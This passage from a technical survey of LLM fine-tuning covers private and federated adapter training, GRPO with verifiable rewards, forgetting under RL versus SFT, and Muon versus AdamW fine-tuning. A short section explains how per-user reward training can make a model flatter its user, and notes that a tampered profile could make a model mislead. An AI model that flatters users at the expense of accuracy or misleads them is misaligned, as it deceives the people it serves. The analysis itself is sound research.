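| 32 | 25 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 1 |

Augenstein and colleagues trained their common adapter with 32 users per step. The noise that private training adds partly cancels out over many steps, but reasonable quality would probably still require far more users per step. They leave differentially private training of the hypernetwork to future work, so the resulting loss of quality is unknown.

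The first row also shows that this method can't protect a personal adapter, because an adapter that hardly depended on the user's data wouldn't be personal. A developer could protect individual messages instead of the whole person, but with eight messages the noise would still be about 100 times as long as the gradient.

### Federated averaging

Federated learning trains a shared model without first collecting everyone's raw data in one place. In federated averaging, a server sends the current weights to many devices. Each device takes several training steps on its own data and returns its new weights $\theta_i$, and the server averages them in proportion to the number of examples $n_i$:

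$$\theta \leftarrow \sum_i\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\theta_i$$

Taking several steps on each device before averaging reduces communication but can reduce quality when users differ. Suppose two users have the same amount of data and their losses are $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $5(\theta-1)^2$. The weight that minimises the combined loss is 0.91. If each device trains until it reaches its own minimum, the devices return 0 and 1, which the server averages to 0.5.

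With LoRA, averaging the factors separately would again introduce cross terms. Sharing and freezing one factor, here $B$, avoids this because the average of $BA_i$ is exactly $B$ times the average of $A_i$. Liu and colleagues describe earlier federated methods that do this.

Federated averaging isn't a substitute for differential privacy, because the returned weights can still reveal private text. It is also impractical for large models on phones, which lack the memory to train them. Augenstein and colleagues suggest a newer form of federated learning that moves the computation to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server. The data then leaves the phone, and users have to rely on the environment to protect it.

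### Learning to please one person

Training on one user's approval removes a safeguard that pooling rewards across users can provide. Suppose flattery earns a reward of +1 from 10% of users and −1 from the rest, and the reference model flatters 5% of the time. If the trainer averages everyone's rewards, flattery scores −0.8, and the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.2$ flatters about 0.1% of the time. At the same $\beta$, a policy trained separately for one of the users who reward flattery flatters 89% of the time.

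Pooling feedback from many users doesn't always prevent flattery, as the GPT-4o rollback showed. But outsiders can notice flattery more easily in a model that everybody uses than in one person's adapter, since that person may be the only one who sees its responses.

The usual measures of personalisation wouldn't detect adapters that flatter users at the expense of accuracy. ROUGE-1 rewards text that resembles what the user wrote, and a win rate based on the user's own preferences counts successful flattery as an improvement. Researchers could test for the problem directly by training adapters for users with known false beliefs and comparing the answers with a pooled model's on both accuracy and user approval.

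Tan and colleagues raise two related concerns but do not test them. An adapter could reinforce prejudices in the user's history, and because a hypernetwork turns a profile directly into behaviour, someone who tampered with the profile could make the model subtly mislead its user.

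## 2024 to 2026: verifiable rewards and why reinforcement learning forgets less

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results and code with tests. A verifiable reward comes from such a check, so nobody needs to judge the answer. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual form as a deterministic rule that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the approach famous. *CAPE* (2025) credits the model with showing that rule-based rewards alone can produce reasoning abilities, without preference data.

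### GRPO: scoring answers against their group

PPO's baseline comes from a value function, usually a network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. With rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage

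$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a group of four answers has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training makes the first and last answers more likely and the other two less likely. If only one of the four were right, its advantage would be 1.73 and the others' −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so training also reinforces a mistaken step in a solution that happens to end correctly.

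The objective puts these advantages into PPO's clipped ratio $\rho$ and subtracts a KL penalty:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

As a side effect of dividing by the length $|y_i|$, each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. A later variant, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, so every token has equal weight.

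*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a KL weight of 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The rewards came from a learned reward model, so GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate ideas, which later recipes combined.

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO, filters such groups out. But Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* that models lose some of their earlier solutions as training continues, because updates for other prompts change the same weights. Average accuracy doesn't show these losses when new successes make up for them. They therefore revisit mastered problems before the losses build up.

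### Why some recipes dropped the KL penalty

*Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025) omit the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. A good solution may need a line of reasoning that the starting model would almost never write. With *DeepSeekMath*'s KL coefficient of 0.04, making an answer with a starting probability of one in a million nearly certain incurs a penalty of $0.04\times\log 10^6 \approx 0.55$, while the reward for a correct answer is at most 1.

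The penalty is also less needed because a rule that compares a final result with the known one, unlike a reward model, works equally well on unusual answers. A checker can still have loopholes, such as tests that miss a bug. Without the penalty, the trainer doesn't need to run a reference model.

### When answers lose their variety

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

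During reinforcement learning, a model's entropy can fall until it gives nearly the same answer every time, which is called entropy collapse. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical symptom, in which Pass@1 (the chance that a single answer is right) rises while Pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right) falls. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten problems, so its Pass@1 is 30% and its Pass@8 is 94%. If training makes it always solve six of them and never the other four, both figures become 60%.

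Variety can shrink even when all right answers receive the same reward. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to a wrong answer, 0.4 to right answer A and 0.1 to right answer B, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The exact policy gradient for an answer's logit is $\pi(y)(R(y)-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward, here 0.5. The gradient is 0.2 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.25 for the wrong answer. A's logit rises four times as fast as B's because the model already gives A more often. If training takes many small steps of this kind on the three logits, B's share of the right answers falls from 20% to about 3% by the time the model is right 99% of the time.

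A KL penalty would counteract this, because the optimum under the penalty keeps the ratio of A to B at 4 to 1. Recipes that drop the penalty to increase exploration therefore also remove something that preserves variety.

One replacement is "Clip-Higher", which *AgentMath* takes from DAPO. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, PPO's objective rewards raising a token's probability from 0.8 to as much as 0.96 in one batch, but from 0.01 to only 0.012. Clip-Higher raises only the upper limit. If that limit is 1.3 instead of 1.2, then over ten batches the probability of a rare but useful token could rise from 0.01 to about 0.14 instead of 0.06. Trainers can also add a small entropy bonus to the objective, though too large a bonus rewards randomness for its own sake.

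### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty did surprisingly little damage to a model's other abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used a binary reward, with GRPO for the language model and a simpler policy-gradient method for the robot. For SFT, they used correct demonstrations, which for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting old abilities.

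With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. SFT reached similar scores on that task only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence on the new task's prompts, with the starting model first:

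$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)\big]$$

This would be very convenient, since a trainer could estimate forgetting without any data from the old tasks.

Most of the evidence comes from a small image network trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with any digit of the right parity counted as a correct label. Forgetting was its loss of accuracy on pictures of clothes, which it had learned to classify earlier. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the SFT and reinforcement-learning runs lay on the same curve. KL divergence in the opposite direction explained 93%, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

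In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would keep the network as close as possible to its starting point. Networks trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than networks trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. So SFT can preserve old abilities well if its examples keep the model close to its starting point.

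A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions tested which part of reinforcement learning mattered. An on-policy method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from both right and wrong answers written in advance, behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own answers therefore seems to matter more than penalising wrong ones.

### Why on-policy training stays close

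The theory in *RL's Razor* covers binary rewards. Discarding the current policy's wrong answers leaves the always-correct distribution closest to that policy, as measured by KL divergence with the new policy as the first argument. A policy-gradient step moves the policy towards that distribution. Under certain conditions, repeated steps lead to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy.

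The earlier model, with 0.5 for the wrong answer, 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, shows how much this can matter. Discarding the wrong answer and rescaling gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, at a cost of

$$\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\Vert\,\text{start}) = 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

If every SFT demonstration uses B, the trained model produces B with probability 1, and its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$. Both models are always right, but the SFT model's divergence is more than three times as large.

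The theorem uses KL(new ‖ start), but the experiments measured KL(start ‖ new). By the second measure, both new policies would be infinitely far from the starting policy, because they give zero probability to an answer that it gave half the time. Real models never reach exactly zero, so the next table leaves 1% probability on the wrong answer.

| | Wrong | A | B | KL(new ‖ start) | KL(start ‖ new) |
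|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B kept in proportion | 0.010 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Small policy-gradient steps | 0.010 | 0.958 | 0.032 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| SFT almost entirely on B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 2.16 | 3.20 |

The two directions give different numbers but the same order. The middle row is the policy that lost its variety in the earlier example. It ends much closer to the start than SFT on B does, but it isn't the closest possible solution, because the theorem assumes each update goes all or nearly all the way to the reweighted distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the theorem's conditions.

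Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism to explain why moving further on a new task should harm an old one. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher may prefer one of them. SFT trains the model to copy that preference, while a reward for correctness treats all three equally. In their simplified classifier, learning the teacher's style on one kind of prompt can raise the score of that style's tokens on other prompts, including tokens that are wrong there. They proved that SFT then causes errors on a task the model had mastered, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference between styles, which is the special case where A and B are equally likely and stay so.

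### Retaining by Doing and the correlation of 0.52

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). Training Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points, while GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks.

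Their GRPO runs used a KL penalty of 0.05, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models on instruction following. They also attribute the advantage to on-policy data and show that the data needn't come from the latest version of the model. SFT on correct answers that the model generated at the start of each pass caused little or no forgetting, whereas SFT on correct answers only from the initial model caused a lot.

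They disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. The correlation between the two was only 0.52, with the starting model as the first argument of the divergence, as in *RL's Razor*. It was calculated from 18 results, one for each combination of two small models, three tasks and three methods. Half of these results are below, with the average loss on other tasks in points and the KL divergence in brackets.

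| | Llama 1B, MMLU | Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | Llama 1B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the starting model's answers | 34.6 (39.3) | 14.0 (3.0) | 25.3 (796.7) |
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 28.9 (48.4) | 11.9 (9.2) | 24.2 (1,254.7) |
| GRPO | 0.3 (4.1) | 0.5 (0.4) | −0.6 (70.6) |

A KL divergence of 70.6 on Countdown came with no forgetting, while 3.0 on MMLU came with a loss of 14 points. The scale differs between tasks, and pooling them weakens the correlation. When calculated separately for each task from the same 18 results, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and about 0.90 for each of the other tasks. But each of these figures uses only six results and mostly reflects the gap between GRPO and SFT. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL divergence forgot less in four of six comparisons. KL divergence therefore seems useful for distinguishing a method that causes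 little forgetting from one that causes a lot on the same task, but not for ranking two similar methods or setting one safe limit for every task.

The two numbers also measure different things. A correlation of 0.52 means a straight line explains about 27% of the variation, whereas the 71% in *RL's Razor* comes from a curve fitted to versions of a single starting model.

*Retaining by Doing* also discusses "forward" and "reverse" KL, but it compares the model with an ideal target policy $\pi^*$ instead of the starting model. SFT minimises the forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\pi)$, and KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$. In simulations with bell curves, reverse KL preserved old knowledge better when the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. It moved the new curve and left the old one nearly intact,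 whereas SFT took probability from the old one. If the new target was far enough away, reinforcement learning forgot too. When the model was a single curve, forward KL preserved old knowledge better, as one would expect, because it penalises a model for missing any of the target's answers.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar model and finds that SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the old curve's weight to zero. Mixing old examples into the training data prevents this, and the old curve's weight then equals their share of the data.

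Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report another apparent exception to *RL's Razor*, in which reinforcement learning retained more than SFT despite a larger KL divergence. But they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one, and their reinforcement learning continued from the SFT model, so this isn't a direct test.

### SFT with gentler settings

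Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting comes from the settings researchers choose for SFT. They reran the experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B had lost 38.5 points while learning MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's score on MMLU and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, gentler settings lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points of earlier ability.

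Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but SFT then failed to reach the same score on the new task. Batch size may explain part of the difference. With smaller batches, a model takes more steps in the same number of passes through the data, so it can still learn at a low rate.

This is strong evidence that SFT doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. The link with KL may still hold, because gentler training may leave the model closer to its starting point. The results also don't show that SFT matches reinforcement learning in general, since Joshi and colleagues mostly compared it with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. That on-policy method worked well over a wider range of settings than SFT, so on-policy training may still be safer for someone who can't test many settings. For both methods, finding good settings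 required testing the model's old abilities.

Forgetting also depends on the source of the demonstrations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside its training data, the smaller Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. Phan and colleagues found that vision-language models often became worse at perception after training on reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on reasoning rewards, its performance on a perception task fell by 7%. A KL penalty may not prevent this because it covers only the training prompts, a weakness InstructGPT also had. Their remedy, like InstructGPT's, is to mix in general data, but they adjust its weight during training.

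### Verifiable rewards are not human preferences

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting comes from tasks with a checkable answer. It doesn't necessarily apply to RLHF, because preferences differ between people and reward models make errors in predicting them.

The theorem in *RL's Razor* doesn't carry over to learned rewards. It assumes that many answers are equally good, so that training can settle on those closest to the starting model, but a learned reward gives nearly every answer a different score. In the earlier RLHF example, three answers had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the best one had a starting probability of 0.1. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives that answer. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 2.30, the same as after training only on B. Dropping the penalty is therefore riskier with a reward model than with a verifiable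 reward, and the reward model may also have given the rare answer its high score by mistake.

InstructGPT is a practical counterexample, since it lost ability in translation and reading despite on-policy training and a KL penalty.

GRPO itself also works with a learned reward, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because it needs only a number for each answer. On-policy sampling should still help somewhat, because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, people can supply the reward instead of an automatic check, provided they judge only whether an answer is correct and not how much they like it.

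## 2025 to 2026: whether fine-tuning must keep the pretraining optimiser

Most fine-tuning experiments use Adam or AdamW on a model pretrained with the same optimiser. Developers have begun to pretrain large models with Muon, so a model may now be fine-tuned with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether switching optimisers does harm, and about whether Muon's pretraining advantage lasts through fine-tuning.

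### How Muon works

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats it as a map from input vectors to output vectors. Any matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values are the stretch factors. Muon keeps a momentum matrix $M$, as SGD with momentum does, but sets all its singular values to 1 before taking the step:

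$$M \leftarrow \mu M + G, \qquad M = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, UV^\top$$

Here $G$ is the gradient, $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, and $U$ and $V$ contain the output and input directions. Suppose the momentum matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stretches the vector (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves (1, −1) at its original length. Setting both factors to 1 gives the identity matrix, which is Muon's step. With steady gradients, Adam's step is close to the sign of each entry:

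$$\text{Muon: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \text{sign step: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sign step multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so it doesn't change the response to the weaker direction. Muon's step changes the response to both directions equally.

Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries and then repeats a Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times:

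$$X \leftarrow aX + b(XX^\top)X + c(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each iteration turns a singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. With the standard coefficients ($a = 3.4445$, $b = −4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$), small values grow quickly, and 0.01 reaches about 0.70 after five iterations. The result is approximate, so in the example, singular values of 0.95 and 0.32 become about 0.75 and 1.13 rather than exactly 1.

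Trainers usually multiply Muon's step by $0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The step's entries are then typically about 0.2 in size, similar to Adam's, so both optimisers can use similar learning rates. Muon stores half as many running averages as AdamW. It trains only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output layer and parameters that aren't matrices.

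In *MuonAll*, Page, Joshi and Sonawane (2025) tried to remove this dependence on AdamW by writing each one-dimensional parameter as a diagonal matrix and passing it through the same iteration. Orthogonalising a diagonal matrix exactly leaves only the signs of its entries, so the method is close to a sign step for these parameters.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) lists Kimi K2 (a trillion weights), Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 as models pretrained with Muon. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) adds DeepSeek-V4, whereas Dereich and colleagues list its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, among the models trained with Adam or an extended version of it. Most open models available for fine-tuning are still pretrained with Adam or AdamW.

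### The first reports of a mismatch

The dispute began with a 2025 paper by the developers of Moonlight, a model pretrained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to Qu and colleagues, the developers found that fine-tuning worked best with the optimiser used in pretraining, whether that was Muon or AdamW. Page and colleagues summarise the same paper as showing that Muon does about as well as AdamW when fine-tuning a public model.

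Page and colleagues also found AdamW and Muon roughly equal on public models of up to 0.5 billion weights, but their evidence is weak. They report no learning-rate sweep, and AdamW beat Muon on six of the nine benchmarks for their largest model. Their validation loss for AdamW on GPT-2 medium, 0.00003, is implausibly low.

Qu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They pretrained two 561-million-weight models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned them to similar benchmark scores. They fine-tuned both on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity fell further for both models when fine-tuning kept the pretraining optimiser. The Adam model's perplexity fell to 0.710 of its value before fine-tuning with Adam and 0.719 with Muon, while the Muon model's fell to 0.716 with Muon and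 0.739 with Adam.

The disadvantage was larger when they fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, on 100,000 mathematics examples. The first three columns of the table come from separate training runs on mathematics, code and general instructions. The last column gives the average score on five commonsense tests after the mathematics training; the average was 63.5 before that training.

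| | School maths, GSM8K (%) | Code, HumanEval (%) | Commonsense (%) | Commonsense after maths training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 61.7 | 35.6 | 67.5 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 57.4 | 34.4 | 67.6 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 27.9 | 67.4 | 57.7 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 29.5 | 67.4 | 56.9 |

In full fine-tuning on mathematics, the model learned less and forgot more with Muon. A more accurate version of the Newton–Schulz iteration raised the GSM8K score only to 57.9, so the approximation explains little of the gap. The gap on code was within the variation between runs, and there was no gap on general instructions.

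### Different norms, different solutions

Many settings of the weights can fit the same data, and Qu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the kind of solution each optimiser favours. They prove this for a linear problem, finding $W$ with $Wx = y$, and use sign steps as a stand-in for Adam. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training starts from zero, the solutions are

$$W_{\text{sign}} = \frac{y\,\text{sign}(x)^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_1}, \qquad W_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

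where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $x$ and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is its length. For $x = (3, 1)$ and $y = 1$, sign steps end at (0.25, 0.25) and Muon at (0.3, 0.1). Both fit the data perfectly. The first has the smallest possible largest entry (the max-norm), and the second has the smallest possible largest singular value (the spectral norm), which for a single row is simply its length.

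Real networks show a related difference. In small GPT-2 models that Liu and colleagues pretrained, the average stable rank was 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, so it is high when many directions matter about equally.

Qu and colleagues suggest that a mismatched optimiser pushes the weights in directions that don't suit this structure and so damages the model's pretrained knowledge. In their sweeps, mismatched pairs did best at lower learning rates than matched pairs and still ended with worse perplexity. This result fits their explanation but doesn't show that the norms themselves cause the damage.

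### LoRA against full fine-tuning

If large updates cause the damage, restricting them should help. LoRA limits updates to a low rank, and it reduced the mismatch in Qu and colleagues' experiments. On WikiText-2, the gap in relative perplexity fell from 0.009 to 0.002 for the Adam model and from 0.023 to 0.014 for the Muon model. On Llama 2-7B, the 4.3-point gap in mathematics almost disappeared.

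About half of that last improvement came from Adam doing worse. LoRA raised Muon's score by 2.2 points and lowered Adam's by 2.0, so full fine-tuning with Adam was still the best choice for mathematics. LoRA's protection against the optimiser mismatch also depended on its rank. On the mathematics data, LoRA with Muon matched or beat LoRA with Adam at low and moderate ranks, but at high ranks the Muon results got worse while the Adam results kept improving. On code, where the mismatch was mild, the two scored similarly at every rank up to 512.

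Full fine-tuning can learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate, so comparing it with LoRA only at each method's highest gain can make LoRA look safer. Suppose full fine-tuning gains 60 points and loses 8 at a high learning rate, or gains 55 and loses 2 at a low one, while LoRA at its best setting gains 55 and loses 4. Comparing the highest gains sets LoRA's loss of 4 against a loss of 8, although full fine-tuning can match LoRA's gain while losing only 2. The same caution applies to the table, which also seems to support the common belief that LoRA "learns less and forgets less", as Biderman and colleagues put it in 2024. With Adam, LoRA scored 2 points lower than full fine-tuning on mathematics and retained about 1 point more on commonsense.

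Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW and with Muon, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, code and general instructions. For every combination of learning rate and training length, they plotted how much the model learned against how much it forgot. The best points form a frontier, along which a model can't learn more without forgetting more. For every LoRA run, some full fine-tuning run with the pretraining optimiser learned more and forgot less. Higher ranks improved LoRA's trade-off.

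The same held for Llama 2-7B on mathematics, where full fine-tuning with AdamW beat LoRA, Muon and the other optimisers they tried. They also reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result when they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned the most. LoRA's low forgetting is therefore no reason to prefer it when the trainer has the resources for full fine-tuning and can test several learning rates. LoRA still saves memory, and Qu and colleagues' evidence indicates that it makes a mismatched optimiser less risky.

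### Why the same optimiser might forget less

Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser gave the best frontier for both GPT-2 models and all three tasks. They call this optimiser-model consistency and trace it to the network's activations.

A small change $\Delta W$ to one layer alters its output on an old input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. As the pretrained model is near a minimum of its loss, they approximate forgetting by the average size of that disturbance:

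$$L_{\text{forget}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\Delta W x\rVert_2^2\big]$$

A sign step that moves every weight by $\epsilon$ can change each output by at most $\epsilon\lVert x\rVert_1$, where $x$ is the layer's input. If $x$ has 4,096 entries and Euclidean length 1, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is 1 when only one entry is nonzero and 64 when all entries have the same magnitude. Sign-like steps can therefore disturb a layer much more when its inputs are spread over many entries. The limit for a Muon step depends on the Euclidean length of $x$, which is the same in both cases.

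Models pretrained with AdamW had much sparser activations than those pretrained with Muon, especially at the inputs to layers, so AdamW seems to produce models that its own steps damage less. Liu and colleagues also prove that keeping the pretraining optimiser gives nearly the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. The proof assumes that activations follow the optimiser's norm closely, which they admit may be a strong assumption.

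When the same optimiser was used for pretraining and fine-tuning, Muon had a clearly better frontier on general instructions and a slightly better one on code. Its frontier on mathematics was slightly worse, even though the Muon model started with a lower loss on the mathematics data (3.20 against 3.51).

Liu and colleagues suspect that models trained with Muon memorise before they have learned patterns. They trained models on a mixture of normal sentences and sentences with the words shuffled, which a model can only memorise. On shuffled text, the Muon model reproduced the next eight tokens 12.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the AdamW model. It did worse on normal text, at 44.8% compared with 49.8%. These results are suggestive, but the test measures exact reproduction of both kinds of text, so it doesn't show how well either model handles new problems.

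### Mixing the two optimisers

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026). They pretrained seven models of 1.2 billion weights on about 24 billion tokens each. At every step, they chose Muon or AdamW at random to make the update, with the probability of Muon ranging from 0 to 1 across the models. They varied the mixture in the same way during SFT, which gave 49 combinations with three runs each.

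The SFT data was Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions, and the score was an average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. To separate the effect of switching from the general quality of each optimiser, they wrote each score as

$$X_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the pretraining mixture, $\beta_j$ is the effect of the SFT mixture and $\gamma_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If matching helps, $\gamma$ should be positive for matched pairs.

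The table shows the four pure combinations. The last column comes from separate models with eight times as much pretraining data.

| Pretraining, then SFT | Average score, 24 billion tokens | Rise in pretraining loss, 24 billion tokens | Average score, 193 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, AdamW | 15.8 | 0.49 | 22.0 |
| AdamW, Muon | 17.2 | 0.73 | 21.9 |
| Muon, AdamW | 17.0 | 0.36 | 24.7 |
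| Muon, Muon | 18.8 | 0.38 | 27.6 |

For the first column, the overall average is 17.2, the AdamW row effect is −0.7 and the AdamW column effect is −0.8, so the predicted score for AdamW in both stages is 15.7. The actual score is 15.8, so $\gamma$ is 0.1. Across the full grid, $\gamma$ for matched pairs ranged from −0.6 to +0.3, about the size of the variation between runs. Using more Muon in SFT generally raised the score, whatever the pretraining optimiser.

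Matching the pretraining optimiser did affect forgetting, which Zhao and colleagues measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text. For the model pretrained with AdamW, SFT with Muon caused about 50% more forgetting than SFT with AdamW. The model pretrained with Muon showed similarly little forgetting with either optimiser. All the runs used the same learning rate, so they don't show how much forgetting each optimiser causes for the same amount of learning.

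SFT changes the data as well as the optimiser, so Zhao and colleagues also continued training on the original pretraining data. At a fixed learning rate, using the same optimiser in both stages worked slightly better than expected. They report that this advantage disappeared when they tuned the learning rate for each pair of optimisers, and conclude that the apparent penalty for switching may come from poor settings. The effects were also very small. For the model pretrained with AdamW, the two optimisers' final losses differed by 0.0012, while pretraining with Muon instead of AdamW lowered the loss by about 0.048.

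The last column of the table fits their conclusion less well. The same calculation on the models with more data gives $\gamma = 0.75$ for both matched pairs, well above the variation between runs. Switching from AdamW to Muon lost no points, but switching from Muon to AdamW lost 2.9. There was only one pretrained model per optimiser, so this may be peculiar to those two models. Still, it makes it harder to assume that the stages are independent for heavily trained models, the kind developers release.

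Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned six public models of up to 14 billion weights, all pretrained with AdamW. Muon had the higher average on five of them. The differences on the Qwen models were mostly small, but on Llama 2-7B Muon led by 41.2 to 38.2. That model scored 52.3% on GSM8K with Muon and 50.4% with AdamW, the reverse of Qu and colleagues' result on the same model. The training data probably explains much of the reversal. Qu and colleagues trained for one pass on mathematics alone, while Zhao and colleagues trained for two passes on a broad mixture, which left fewer untrained subjects on which performance could fall. Qu and colleagues also swept the learning rate separately for each optimiser, while Zhao and colleagues used the same rate for both optimisers on each model.

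### A reversal with more pretraining data

Someone adapting a finished model can choose only the fine-tuning optimiser. A developer training a model from scratch also has to decide whether pretraining with Muon or AdamW will give the better model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

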